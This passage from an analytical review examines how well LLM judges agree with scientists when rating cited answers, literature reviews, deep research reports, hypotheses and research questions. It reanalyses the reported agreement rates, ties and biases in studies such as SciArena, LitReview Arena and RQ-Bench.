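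General users seem less discerning. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes from the public on chatbots that search the web. The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209, about five times as high as on SciArena. In about 800 conversations, an LLM-based pipeline compared each claim in the answers with the page it cited. Users rewarded irrelevant citations (0.27) almost as much as supporting ones (0.29), and contradicting citations had no clear effect.

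The comparison is suggestive, but the two studies grouped citations differently. SciArena's negative coefficient may come partly from contradictions, because Zhao and colleagues merged contradicting citations with irrelevant ones. Language models assigned the labels in both studies. Both results are also correlations, and an answer with accurate citations is probably better in other ways too. Still, the public's votes are a poor substitute for researchers' votes for judging whether an answer is grounded.

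Hou and colleagues' reanalysis of 12,249 SciArena votes changes the picture for length. They estimated the effects of length, citations and content together, while allowing for differences between systems, subjects and types of question. They then had four open models judge the same pairs in both orders. The figures show how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning changes when its lead over the other answer on a feature grows by one standard deviation:

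| Feature | Researchers | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 30B | Skywork Critic 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | −1.2* | +10.1 | +11.1 | +9.4 | 0.0* |
| Number of citations | −3.5 | −2.1 | +1.4* | −0.4* | −12.8 |
| Variety of sources | +1.8 | +7.5 | +5.2 | +6.2 | +7.0 |
| Content the other answer lacks | +4.2 | +11.3 | +13.5 | +18.0 | +9.2 |

*\* Not statistically distinguishable from zero.*

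Researchers do not favour longer answers once the analysis accounts for content. The original paper found a positive coefficient for length, possibly because longer answers tend to say more. Three of the four judges, all models from 2024 or 2025, strongly favoured longer answers even with content held constant. Skywork, the only judge trained specifically to compare answers, did not, but it penalised extra citations much more than the researchers did.

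Human votes are noisy, which shrinks all the researchers' estimates and may be why the judges' preferences for varied sources and new content look much stronger. Noise can't explain the difference on length, because the researchers' estimate there is slightly negative. The analysis is correlational, so controlled rewrites are a better test of whether length itself changes a verdict.

When Hou and colleagues told the judges not to let length influence them, each judge gave the same verdict as before on at least 97% of pairs. Asking for step-by-step reasoning changed more verdicts, up to 16% for Gemma, but the paper doesn't report whether the changed verdicts matched the researchers' votes more often.

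Researchers do sometimes prefer longer answers. In ResearchQA, a smaller dataset with 169 usable comparisons, annotators with PhD-level training favoured longer answers by 21 points, more than any of the judges did. They also penalised answers by 10 points when the in-text citations didn't match the reference list. None of the four judges clearly penalised these mismatches, although checking for them requires no outside source.

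### Whole literature reviews

In *LitReview Arena*, a separate project from SciArena, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected votes on complete drafts of literature reviews. They recruited 105 people with experience of writing AI papers and matched them to topics they knew, all taken from highly cited surveys. For each pair of drafts, the experts voted separately on coverage of the literature, support for claims, structure, research suggestions and overall usefulness. They could follow the citations and look up other papers. Some of the drafts were written by people, and the AI drafts won only 208 of 904 decisive comparisons against them (23%) on overall usefulness.

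Zhao, Chen and colleagues then gave 500 of these comparisons to a single judge, the July 2025 version of Qwen3-235B. They also used Spearman's correlation to compare its ranking of the ten sources of drafts (nine AI systems and the human writers) with the experts' ranking. Like Kendall's tau, Spearman's correlation runs from −1 to 1, but one large displacement lowers it more than several small ones.

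| Question | Judge matches expert | Experts match each other | Correlation of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature coverage | 58.6% | 83.3% | 0.552 |
| Claim support | 55.4% | 55.6% | 0.442 |
| Paper structure | 59.8% | 63.9% | 0.467 |
| Research suggestions | 62.0% | 55.6% | 0.430 |
| Overall utility | 60.6% | 86.1% | 0.467 |

The matching rates are not directly comparable with SciArena-Eval's because the judge received half a point, whatever it answered, when an expert voted for a tie or "both bad". This pulls every score towards 50%. If a fifth of the votes were neutral, for example, a score of 60.6% would correspond to 63% on the remaining votes.

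The paper argues that judges fail mainly at synthesis, on questions such as structure and research suggestions. Its own figures don't support this well. On both coverage and overall utility, the judge's agreement with experts is about 25 points lower than the experts' agreement with each other. On research suggestions, the judge agrees with experts more often than they agree with each other, and on claim support the two rates are equal. The rates of agreement between experts are also uncertain. All five are multiples of 1/36, which suggests they come from only about 36 pairs of verdicts. The margin of error would then be 11 to 16 points.

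The judge's clearest failure was on the human drafts, which the experts ranked first of ten for overall utility and the judge ranked eighth. The two rankings of the nine AI systems are almost identical. The published ratings correlate at 0.97 for those nine and 0.64 for all ten. (The 0.64 is higher than the reported 0.467, perhaps because the reported figure uses only the experts' votes on the 500 sampled comparisons.) So this judge could have ranked the AI systems quite well, but its results would have wrongly suggested that most of them write better reviews than people do.

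The same error probably explains much of the low matching rate. Human drafts appear in roughly 30% of the expert judgments. If the 500 comparisons have the same mix and the judge nearly always chose the AI draft, more than half of its misses came from pairs that included a human draft. Zhao, Chen and colleagues suspect that the judge mistakes model-like fluency for quality. That is plausible, but the human drafts may also differ in length or layout, and the study didn't vary these separately. Adding a second judge from another company would have helped little, because DeepSeek-V3.2 agreed with Qwen3 on 74.7% of the overall verdicts, more often than Qwen3 agreed with the experts.

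Other judges came much closer to the experts' ranking on overall utility without any special preparation. The correlation was 0.770 for GPT-5.4 (2026) and 0.809 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), so Qwen3's 0.467 doesn't hold for LLM judges in general. GPT-5.4 was still poor at ranking the systems by how well they supported their claims, with a correlation of 0.370. The paper doesn't report how often these two judges agreed with the experts on single comparisons, so we can't tell whether they would also beat Qwen3's 60.6%.

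Zhao, Chen and colleagues built LitJudge to correct the judge's preferences by adding examples to its prompt. These include up to three past comparisons with a similar structure and three on similar topics, each with the experts' verdicts, plus three research gaps taken from human-written reviews. LitJudge raised Qwen3's correlation on overall utility from 0.467 to 0.792, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 0.809 to 0.976. The same number of randomly chosen examples raised Qwen3's correlation to 0.634, so about half of its gain didn't depend on careful selection. The examples may work partly by getting the judge to identify human drafts and favour them. That would correct the rankings on this leaderboard, but it wouldn't help the judge distinguish sound AI-written reviews from unsound ones.

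## Detailed expert annotation of long research reports

A vote records which report an expert prefers, but not whether the expert noticed a weak citation or a missing topic. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) studied the reasons for such votes by having experts grade reports on each criterion and comparing the grades with an LLM judge's. They tested ScholarQA-CS2, an Allen Institute benchmark of 200 real questions about computer science. The reports came from deep research systems, which search for sources in several steps and write long answers with citations.

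### Four metrics instead of one verdict

The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash from 2025, doesn't pick a winner directly. It scores each report on four metrics:

| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Answer recall | Share of the points on a question-specific rubric that the report covers |
| Answer relevance | Share of paragraphs that directly address the question |
| Citation precision | Share of citations that at least partly support the claim they are attached to |
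| Citation recall | Share of claims that their citations fully support |

The overall score is the plain average, so a report with 0.80 for answer recall, 0.90 for relevance, 0.75 for citation precision and 0.60 for citation recall would get 0.76. This judge can check citations better than the SciArena judges could, because most of the systems supply excerpts from their sources. If only a source's title is available, the judge can award half credit.

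Claude Opus 4 writes the rubrics by collecting candidate points from several reports and merging them. These rubrics won 70% of their matches when experts ranked them against two alternatives, while rubrics written by people won 28%. However, two of the three criteria in that test concerned coverage, which favours a long list.

### How often the judge matched the experts

Hwang and colleagues hired five experts, four with PhDs and one with a master's degree. In the main setting, each expert received random questions, read three reports on each, and awarded gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. This took 45 to 50 minutes per question. Each question's three reports formed three pairs, so the 200 questions gave 600 pairs, each rated by two experts. The judge's scores were almost never equal, so the researchers counted small differences as ties, choosing the cut-off that made the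 judge tie about as often as the experts did.

Two experts gave the same verdict on 55.0% of pairs, and the judge matched an expert on 51.6%. That looks like a coin flip, but there are three possible verdicts. If two raters each call a tie on a share $t$ of pairs and otherwise pick either report equally often, they agree by chance at a rate of

$$p_e = t^2 + \frac{(1-t)^2}{2}$$

The paper doesn't give the tie rate, which affects how often raters would agree by chance. Chance agreement is 42% if raters call ties on a tenth of pairs and 33% if they do so on a third. If they do so on a fifth, it is 36%, which would give the judge a kappa of 0.24 and the experts 0.30. The judge did only slightly better than chance.

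Hwang and colleagues also report that agreement between experts rises to 82.9% with half credit for pairs that only one expert called a tie. That figure is too high for half credit, which could raise agreement to at most 77.5% even if it applied to all of the 45% of pairs on which they didn't agree. Full credit would fit, and would mean that the experts picked opposite winners on only 17% of pairs, while on another 28% one called a tie and the other picked a winner.

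Disagreement between experts explains only part of the judge's low score. When both experts gave the same verdict on a pair, the judge matched them only 62.4% of the time. A judge that got all of those pairs right, and sided with one of the two experts on every other pair, would have matched 77.5% of the experts' verdicts. The actual judge failed to match 48% of them. Disagreement between experts accounts for about 22 of those 48 percentage points, and the judge accounts for the other 26.

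### How much depends on the systems compared

Averaging over many questions brought the judge closer to the experts, as in the earlier invented example with two judges. Kendall's tau between them was 0.25 for single reports and 0.40 for the ranking of the six systems. But with only six systems, swapping two neighbours in the ranking changes tau by 0.13, so 0.40 is a rough figure.

Most of the disagreement about the ranking concerned one system, Elicit, which the judge ranked second and the experts fifth. Without Elicit, tau rises to 0.70, and to 1.00 on the pairs where the experts agreed. In the final rankings, the judge and the experts order four of the fifteen pairs of systems differently, and three of those four include Elicit.

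Hwang and colleagues suspect that their own formatting contributed to this, because converting all reports to one layout may have made Elicit's harder to read than its developers intended. Researchers in a follow-up study also often found Elicit's claims confusing. The experts may therefore have penalised poor presentation, which none of the four metrics measures. But it would be wrong to treat 0.70 as the judge's true performance, because Hwang and colleagues removed Elicit after seeing that it caused disagreement. A new set of systems could include another that does the same.

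The matching rate also depends heavily on how similar the systems are in quality:

| Systems compared | Experts match each other | Judge matches expert |
|---|---|---|
| Best two | 55.3% | 43.4% |
| Best three | 57.0% | 44.6% |
| All six | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| Best, middle and worst | 64.1% | 71.4% |
| Best and worst | 73.1% | 83.7% |

The same judge and experts thus produce rates from 43% to 84%. The judge is better than a second expert at telling the best system from the worst, but it is close to chance at telling the two best systems apart, which is the comparison developers usually care about.

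Changing the model made much less difference. Hwang and colleagues reran the test with six configurations: Gemini 2.5 Flash again, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with and without reasoning, GPT-5.1 without reasoning, and GPT-5 with reasoning on half the questions. The matching rate ranged from 51.5% for GPT-5 to 57.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, and the system-level tau ranged from 0.40 to 0.53. All of these models date from 2025 and used the same four metrics with equal weights, so a late-2026 model or a different scoring method might do better.

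### Does the judge match non-specialists better?

In two smaller settings, experts graded each report on the four criteria before ranking it, which took about 90 minutes per question. In the near-expert setting, four of the experts each chose five questions in or near their own field, giving 60 pairs. In the deep-expert setting, all five experts each wrote five questions on topics they knew very well, giving 75 pairs. The judge matched the near-experts' overall preferences on 65.0% of pairs and the deep experts' on 57.3%. Hwang and colleagues conclude that an LLM judge can stand in for a general researcher but not yet for a specialist.

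These figures are weak evidence for that claim, though it may be true. The judge matched 39 of 60 verdicts in one setting and 43 of 75 in the other, so six more matches in the second setting would have closed the gap. The 7.7-point difference is about one standard error, and that calculation overstates the precision because it treats the three pairs from each question as independent.

Besides differing in expertise, the two settings used different questions. The deep-expert setting also added a fifth expert, who specialises in mathematics, and replaced Elicit with another system, Falcon. Replacing Elicit should, if anything, have raised agreement, so it probably doesn't explain the drop.

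Agreement between the judge and the experts was lowest, at 51.6%, on the random questions, where the experts had the least specialised knowledge. This is also the opposite of what we would expect if expertise lowered agreement. But this comparison is also imperfect, because in the smaller settings the experts ranked the reports just after grading them on the judge's own criteria, which may have moved their preferences closer to the judge's.

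The results for individual criteria are mixed. Agreement on citation recall was lower for deep experts than for near-experts (53.3% versus 63.3%), agreement on relevance was higher (54.7% versus 43.3%), and agreement on the other two criteria was nearly the same.

A follow-up on relevance gives better evidence that specialists behave differently. Experts reviewed 151 passages on which they had disagreed with the judge, and read its reasoning where available. They could keep their answer, switch to the judge's, or call the disagreement subjective. In both settings they kept their answer only about 15–17% of the time. Near-experts switched more often, while deep experts more often called the disagreement subjective. This difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.004), but the test treats the 151 passages as independent when at most five people reviewed them. Switching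 doesn't prove that the expert's first answer was wrong, since a fluent explanation can persuade someone who doesn't know the topic well.

### The same criteria, weighted differently

The detailed grades show that overall preference is a poor test of a single metric. In the near-expert setting, the judge's answer recall score matched the experts' overall preference on only 25.0% of pairs, but it matched their ratings of answer recall on 58.3%.

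The experts also differed in what they valued. One, whom the paper calls FancyFox, tended to prefer reports they had rated as relevant and complete. Another, WoolyCat, gave more weight to relevance and to whether citations fully supported the claims. Organisation, background and flow, which the benchmark doesn't measure, mattered more to some experts than to others. No fixed set of weights can match all these preferences. Each expert annotated at most 30 pairs in detail, so some of the apparent differences are probably noise.

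Weighting can't explain the whole gap, however, because the judge matched the experts' ratings of single criteria on just 43% to 63% of pairs.

Part of the mismatch on citations arose because the experts and the judge checked different claims. Each expert picked five to eight central claims per report, while the judge worked through the report section by section. Hwang and colleagues therefore had 15 researchers in AI and language processing assess 80 claims that the judge had also assessed. The researchers and the judge agreed in 69% of cases on whether a claim had full support, and in 75% on whether an individual citation backed its claim. These rates aren't comparable with the earlier ones, because they come from yes-or-no questions about single claims instead of comparisons between reports.

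The judge accepted a claim that the researcher considered not fully supported in 85% of their disagreements about claims, or about 21 of the 80 claims. Having the source text therefore doesn't guarantee a strict check, at least with this judge.

### Why the benchmarks' agreement rates can't be ranked

Hwang and colleagues also list the agreement rates that other benchmarks report. The rate is about 50% for *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024), 71.3% for *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) and about 75% for *ResearchQA* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025). These numbers might seem to show which judges are best, but they measure different things:

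| Study | Judge | Judge–expert | Expert–expert | What counts as a judge–expert match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 51.6% | 55.0% | Same winner or a tie, six systems |
| *OpenScholar* | Prometheus 2 (2024) | about 50% | 68% | Same score from 1 to 5 |
| *DeepResearch Bench* | Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview (2025) | 71.3% | 68.4% | Same winner as the average of three experts' scores, four systems |
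| *ResearchQA* | GPT-4.1-mini with rubrics (2025) | about 75% | 84% | Same winner as most experts, no ties, two systems |

The two *OpenScholar* figures can't be compared with each other. The 68% is how often two experts gave the same verdict on a pair, with ties allowed. The 50% is how often the judge gave a report exactly the same score as an expert for organisation or coverage. Many of the mismatches were between neighbouring scores, such as 4 and 5. The correlations are a better guide to how well this judge did. They ranged from 0.10 to 0.34 for these two criteria and were slightly negative for relevance.

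*DeepResearch Bench* compared the judge with the average of three experts' scores, which is less noisy than the single expert's view behind the experts' 68.4%. The judge's higher rate of 71.3% therefore doesn't establish that it beats the experts. The test used 50 tasks in Chinese, and the experts had master's degrees and relevant experience. Agreement depended heavily on the scoring method. The same judge matched the experts on 71.3% of pairs when given criteria written for each task and a reference report, 66.6% without the reference, and 58.9% with a plain prompt. Replacing Gemini as the judge with o3, o4-mini or Claude 3.7 Sonnet lowered agreement by at most about three points.

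A high system-level correlation can be a poor guide to agreement on single reports. The plain prompt's average scores for the four systems correlated with the experts' at 0.989, even though it missed about 41% of pairs.

*ResearchQA* made agreement easier by removing ties from the expert labels and giving the judge partial credit when it was undecided. It also asks for answers of about 250 words, which are much easier to compare than long reports. Its judge compares the two answers in both orders, then adds points for each rubric item an answer covers. Adding the rubric narrowed the gap between judge and experts from 12.7 points to 9.6.

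Narrower questions usually produce higher agreement. In *DeepScholar-Bench* (Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), the judge matched the majority judgment of computer science PhD students on 83.3% of labels for key facts, but on only 71.4% of comparisons of organisation. Agreement was lowest, at 65.9%, on the importance of references, which takes knowledge of the field to judge. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used even narrower questions, splitting each task into about 300 checks of whether a report covers a particular relationship between two topics. Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts reached a macro-F1 of 0.893 out of 1 against human labels. (Macro-F1 combines precision and recall, giving each type of verdict equal weight.) But this agreement can't show whether the chosen relationships, which came from Wikipedia, are the ones that matter to an expert.

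Agreement can also be high because annotators see the judge's answer first. In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), five annotators with research experience read the judge's scores and reasons for 254 criteria and marked each as reasonable or unreasonable. They marked 97.5% as reasonable.

Some studies also underestimate how closely a model could match expert preferences. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) has unusually good data, with three expert votes on each of 5,651 pairs of reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and the paper treats this as a practical upper bound for its trained model, which reached 65.7%. But the experts were unanimous on 57.8% of pairs. If the rest split two to one, a model that always chose the majority's answer would match about 86% of the individual votes, so the trained model has much more room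 for improvement than the paper suggests.

A newer judge came close to the highest possible agreement with experts, though on a tiny sample. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five experts compared each of ten pairs of AI-written research reports. GPT-5.5 matched 68% of their verdicts, while two experts matched each other 58% of the time. If every expert picked a winner, no judge could have matched more than 72% to 78% of the verdicts. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.5's agreement is wide, from 54% to 80%, so a larger test with a 2026 model would be valuable.

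### What scientists look for, and what they miss

All these studies gave experts criteria or asked for an overall verdict. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) from NASA and the University of Minnesota instead asked scientists which errors they noticed. The team first analysed 68 questions that two scientists had written about their own papers and a language model's answers to them. They used the scientists' comments to build a schema of 20 error patterns in seven categories: incorrect answers, hallucinations (invented content), incomplete answers, misread questions, poor synthesis, formatting problems and system failures.

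Expertise changed which errors people saw. One answer described how a microphone array was tested before its use in the field. The model's developer noted that the answer lacked detail, while the scientist saw that it left out the main early test, which had provided most of the lessons about the array.

Ten other scientists then tested the schema. Each wrote twelve questions about three of their own papers and commented freely on the answers, then went through them again with a checklist based on the schema. The table shows how many scientists reported each error:

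| Error | Without checklist | With checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterprets the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Misses the main point | 8 | 1 |
| Misreads the question | 8 | 1 |
| Treats each paper in isolation | 8 | 1 |
| Too wordy | 8 | 0 |
| Invents citation details | 1 | 8 |

The scientists caught substantive errors without help. One asked what a diffractive optic is and got an answer that listed reflection, refraction and absorption among the processes it uses. The scientist pointed out that the device works by diffraction alone. Another answer was accurate but described the properties of these optics when the question was how people make them.

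By contrast, only one scientist noticed the invented citations at first, after finding an error in their own name. Eight noticed them when using the checklist, but rereading the answers may also have helped, since the study had no group that reread them without the checklist.

The scientists' priorities also conflicted. Some wanted full technical detail that others found too wordy. Some valued it when the model admitted it didn't know, while others found this frustrating. This supports Hwang and colleagues' finding that experts weigh the same qualities differently.

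The answers came from Mixtral 8x7B, a small model from 2023 that couldn't read figures, so the frequency of each error is weak evidence about current systems. The scientists' oversights are more likely to recur with newer systems, because they depend on the scientists' habits and on how long it takes to check a reference. If experts vote without checking citations, a judge that correctly rejects a report for an invented reference may be counted as disagreeing with them. A checklist would make the expert labels more reliable on citations, but poor synthesis and missed main points would still be hard to score with ScholarQA-CS2's four metrics, because a report can cover every rubric point and cite each claim correctly without connecting the papers it describes.

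## Scientists' ratings of hypotheses, research questions and research plans

LLM judges mostly agree only weakly with experts on hypotheses and research plans, though some of the lowest published figures result from how researchers counted ties. Experts can check a literature review against its sources, but to rate a proposal for work that nobody has done yet, they have to know what the field has already tried and guess whether the idea would hold up.

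### Authors rate hypotheses about their own research puzzles

*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest study of this kind. The team collected 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences. For each preprint, a language model summarised the background and the puzzle its authors had set out to solve, without revealing their hypotheses. Twenty-six models then proposed hypotheses from such summaries alone, and each participating author rated five hypotheses for their own puzzle.

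The authors scored each idea from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility (whether an experiment could test it) and probability (how likely it is to be true). They also rated how willing they would be to pursue it. Before rating, they had to pass a short test of the definitions. One test question asks why urban high-school students do worse in science than suburban ones. According to the background provided, researchers have already studied class size, so "larger classes" is the less novel answer. The more novel one is that information-dense cities train the brain to respond fast at the expense of slow reasoning. Novelty here mainly means departing from the given background, which isn't the same as being absent from the literature.

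Of the 112,101 scientists invited, 6,749 took part, and 5,259 (just under 5% of those invited) supplied the 25,139 usable sets of ratings. They resembled the non-respondents in career length, publications, citations and earlier use of AI. Scientists with strong views about AI may still have been more likely to answer, which this comparison wouldn't show.

Three judges from 2025 scored the same hypotheses with the same definitions: Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini Deep Research, which searches the web. No judge's scores correlated with the authors' scores above 0.35 on any dimension. o4-mini Deep Research did best, and probability was the easiest dimension to match. Bao and colleagues also tried adding the author's own hypotheses to the prompt to convey the author's perspective. This helped in most settings, but not significantly for o4-mini Deep Research. That model's novelty scores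 became less accurate when the papers it retrieved and the author's hypotheses conflicted about what was new.

A correlation can be translated into an approximate matching rate. If both sets of scores follow a normal distribution with correlation $r$, the judge and the author rank two random hypotheses the same way with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

Even a judge at the top of the observed range ($r$ = 0.35) would get only 61% of pairs right.

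### Clustered scores and the ties they cause

The judges' scores clustered a little above the middle of the scale, while the authors regularly used its extremes. Telling the judges to give a 1 or a 9 when an idea was clearly poor or excellent raised the standard deviation of their scores by only 0.33 points.

Clustered scores can still rank ideas correctly. A judge that gives 6, 7 and 8 where an author gives 2, 5 and 8 puts the three ideas in the same order. But whole-number scores in a narrow range produce many ties. A judge that gives half of all ideas a 7, a quarter a 6 and a quarter an 8 would give two unrelated ideas the same score 37.5% of the time, compared with 11% for a judge that used all nine scores equally often.

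These ties matter in the study's second test, which uses 5,000 pairs of hypotheses, each rated by the same author. Bao and colleagues removed the pairs that the author had scored equally. They tested each judge in two ways, first by comparing its separate scores for the two hypotheses and then by asking it directly which was better. The table shows how often the judge matched the author under each method:

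| Judge | Novelty: scores / direct | Feasibility: scores / direct | Probability: scores / direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini Deep Research | 43% / 61% | 41% / 59% | 55% / 61% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% / 55% | 40% / 56% | 48% / 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% / 53% | 36% / 58% | 43% / 60% |

Gemini probably scored only 30% on novelty because ties counted as errors. A prediction was correct only if it favored the same hypothesis as the author did, and the paper attributes the results below 50% to judges giving both hypotheses similar scores. Without ties, reversing Gemini's verdicts would give a judge that was right 70% of the time, which would be remarkable.

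We can estimate how many ties this would take. If a judge ties on a share $t$ of pairs and is right on a share $c$ of the others, its matching rate is $(1-t)c$. Suppose Gemini is as accurate on the pairs it doesn't tie as it is when it chooses directly, so $c$ = 0.53. Its matching rate of 30% would then mean it tied on 43% of pairs. With half credit for ties, it would score 52%, close to the 53% it gets when choosing directly. The same assumption gives tie rates of 10% to 43% for the nine results in the table.

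The direct choices, at 53% to 61%, are therefore a better estimate of what these judges can do. They are weak, but not worse than chance. Swapping the two hypotheses also changed the results considerably, as did asking which one was worse instead of which was better.

### Why automatic novelty measures fail

Researchers also use simpler measures of novelty that don't rely on a model's judgment. Bao and colleagues tested several on the same pairs, and all performed close to chance. N-gram novelty is the share of two- or three-word sequences that the hypothesis and the background don't have in common. Semantic distance measures how far apart their embeddings are. Conditional perplexity measures how improbable the wording of the hypothesis is, according to a language model, given the background.

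All three measure how far a text departs from the background, which it can do without containing a new idea. In the school example, "pupils learn less when one adult has to supervise many of them" shares almost no word pairs with a background that mentions class size, so it would get a high n-gram novelty score even though it only restates a known explanation. The perplexity scores from four models correlated with one another at 0.84 to 0.94, but hardly at all with the authors' novelty ratings.

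Searching the literature is a more promising way to judge novelty. Shahid, Radensky and colleagues (2025), in *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas*, built a checker that retrieves related papers, reranks them and has a language model compare the idea with them to judge its novelty. It achieved about 13% higher agreement than earlier approaches. Bao and colleagues' study also supports this, since the judge with web search outperformed the other two, though it differed from them in other ways as well.

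Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, found that LLMs' reasoning about novelty closely resembled human reasoning, but the verdicts of even leading reasoning models diverged considerably from human ones. A judge's convincing explanation is therefore weak evidence that its verdict is right.

### A model trained on the scientists' ratings

The authors' ratings contain patterns that a model can learn. Bao and colleagues used them to train a reward model, which reads an idea and returns a number for how highly people would rate it. They started from Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, and trained it on pairs of hypotheses to minimise

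$$L = -\log \sigma(\Delta - \lambda m)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the model's score for the hypothesis the author preferred minus its score for the other one, and $m$ is the gap between the author's two ratings. $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. With $\lambda = 0$ this is the Bradley–Terry model. A positive $\lambda$ pushes the model to score hypotheses rated 9 and 2 further apart than hypotheses rated 6 and 5.

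Each author's five ratings give ten pairs of hypotheses, but the training used only the four pairs of neighbouring hypotheses. When it also included the pairs that follow from these (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C), accuracy rose to nearly 90% on the training data but fell below 60% on new pairs.

| Model | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on biologists' ratings, tested on biology | 69% | 62% | 67% |
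| Trained on social scientists' ratings, tested on social science | 64% | 62% | 67% |
| Best existing reward model (Skywork-Reward-V2) | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| o4-mini Deep Research, choosing directly | 61% | 59% | 61% |

The biology model beats the best existing reward model by 14 points on average. It leads o4-mini's direct choices by only 3 to 8 points, even though o4-mini had no training on these ratings. The table covers the two fields with enough data for a specialised model to do well. In chemistry, the specialised model scored 48% on feasibility. A single model trained on all four fields scored between 57% and 68%, depending on the field and dimension.

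The trained model's prompt also included the author's own hypotheses, which o4-mini did not have when choosing directly. This is a considerable advantage, since the authors' ratings depended on how closely an idea resembled their own. For each 0.1 increase in cosine similarity between an AI hypothesis and the author's, the author rated the AI hypothesis about 0.34 points more probable and 0.32 points less novel on the nine-point scale. A model could therefore predict many ratings just by comparing the two texts. Retraining the model without the authors' hypotheses would show how much of its accuracy depends on them.

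The authors' preference for familiar ideas may be partly a bias, but there are also good reasons for it. An author who has tested a hypothesis may know that similar ones are probably true, and an idea they have already had is not new to them. However, authors were more willing to pursue ideas like their own even after the analysis accounted for their ratings of novelty, feasibility and probability, which looks more like personal taste or the convenience of working on something familiar.

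When a tool suggests next steps to a particular scientist, the judge should predict that scientist's taste, among other things. Taste is less suitable for judging whether an idea would be new to the field. Only the author rated each hypothesis, so we can't tell how often a second specialist would have agreed.

In deciding which ideas to pursue, the scientists gave an extra point for probability about two and a half times as much weight as an extra point for novelty or feasibility. This preference was stronger in biology and medicine than in the social sciences. A judge that averaged the three scores would therefore rank novel but improbable ideas higher than these scientists did, even if each score were perfect.

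### What the 61% baseline measures

Bao and colleagues compared the trained model's accuracy with how often peer reviewers agree. They took reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences and paired papers from the same conference. When the first-listed reviewer of paper A gave a higher score than the first-listed reviewer of paper B, they checked whether the second-listed reviewer of paper A also gave a higher score than the second-listed reviewer of paper B. The two sets of reviewers agreed 61.0% of the time, averaged over 1,000 random choices of reviewer positions.

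The first-listed reviewers of two papers are usually different people. If a strict reviewer scores A and a generous one scores B, their scores can reverse the preference that either would have had after scoring both. This lowers agreement, which is why the paper treats 61% as a minimum that a reliable model should exceed. The reviewers also gave overall scores to whole papers, many of them in computer science, while the authors surveyed rated short hypotheses on separate dimensions. Exceeding 61% therefore doesn't show that the trained model predicts an author's ratings as well as a colleague would.

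If the figure of 61% agreement between experts did apply to hypotheses, the earlier calculation would put the highest possible matching rate for a judge between 61% and 73%. The biology model would be near that maximum, and o4-mini's direct choices would be about level with the reviewers. The paper's conclusion that existing judges fall below the human baseline thus depends on which of the two scoring methods we use.

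### Research questions: experts and judges lean opposite ways

*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) compared AI-written research questions with ones that real authors had pursued. A research question specifies what to study without proposing an answer or a method, so a rater can consider its novelty without asking whether a method would work.

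Their benchmark, RQ-Bench, contains 1,434 questions from 746 well-cited computer science papers. Language models identified the earlier work that most influenced each paper and the gaps in that work that the authors addressed. Gemini 3.1 Pro then worded the question that connected those gaps to the paper's contribution. Human checkers reviewed a sample of 50 questions and agreed every time that the paper addressed the question. The models under test read the same earlier work and wrote five questions of their own. Since a model also worded the authors' questions, a difference between human and machine prose can't explain the results.

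Two judges from 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored the questions from 0 to 3 for originality, non-obviousness and how well they addressed a gap. When Gemini scored each question separately, GPT-5.5's best question scored higher than the authors' for non-obviousness in 44.5% of cases and tied in 48.4%. When Gemini saw all six questions together, GPT-5.5's best question won in 79.3% of cases. With DeepSeek, the same change raised GPT-5.5's share of wins from 43.3% to 53.3%.

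These percentages exaggerate the judges' preference because they compare the best of five GPT-5.5 questions with the authors' single question. If a judge scored all six at random, without ties, the highest-scoring of the five would beat the authors' question in 5/6, or 83%, of cases. Gemini's 79.3% is close to that, so it doesn't show that the judge would prefer a typical GPT-5.5 question to the authors'.

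The comparison with experts is more informative. For 50 sets of questions, two experts from the relevant fields compared the authors' question with GPT-5.5's best one without knowing which was which. They rated only non-obviousness:

| Rater | Authors' question | GPT-5.5's question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 78% | 14% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 82% | 10% |
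| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18% | 52% | 30% |

The experts favoured the authors' questions, while the judges favoured GPT-5.5's. The first expert chose the authors' questions 39 times to 7, a margin too large to be chance. The second chose them 28 times to 19, which could easily happen with someone who had no preference.

The selection of the best question may also have affected this test. The judges' own scores probably determined which of the five questions the experts saw. If so, each pair included a question that the judges already rated highly, which would inflate the judges' 82% and 52% but wouldn't explain why the experts preferred the authors' questions. Hindsight might explain some of that preference, because the authors' questions came from successful papers and the model that worded them had information about what those papers had achieved.

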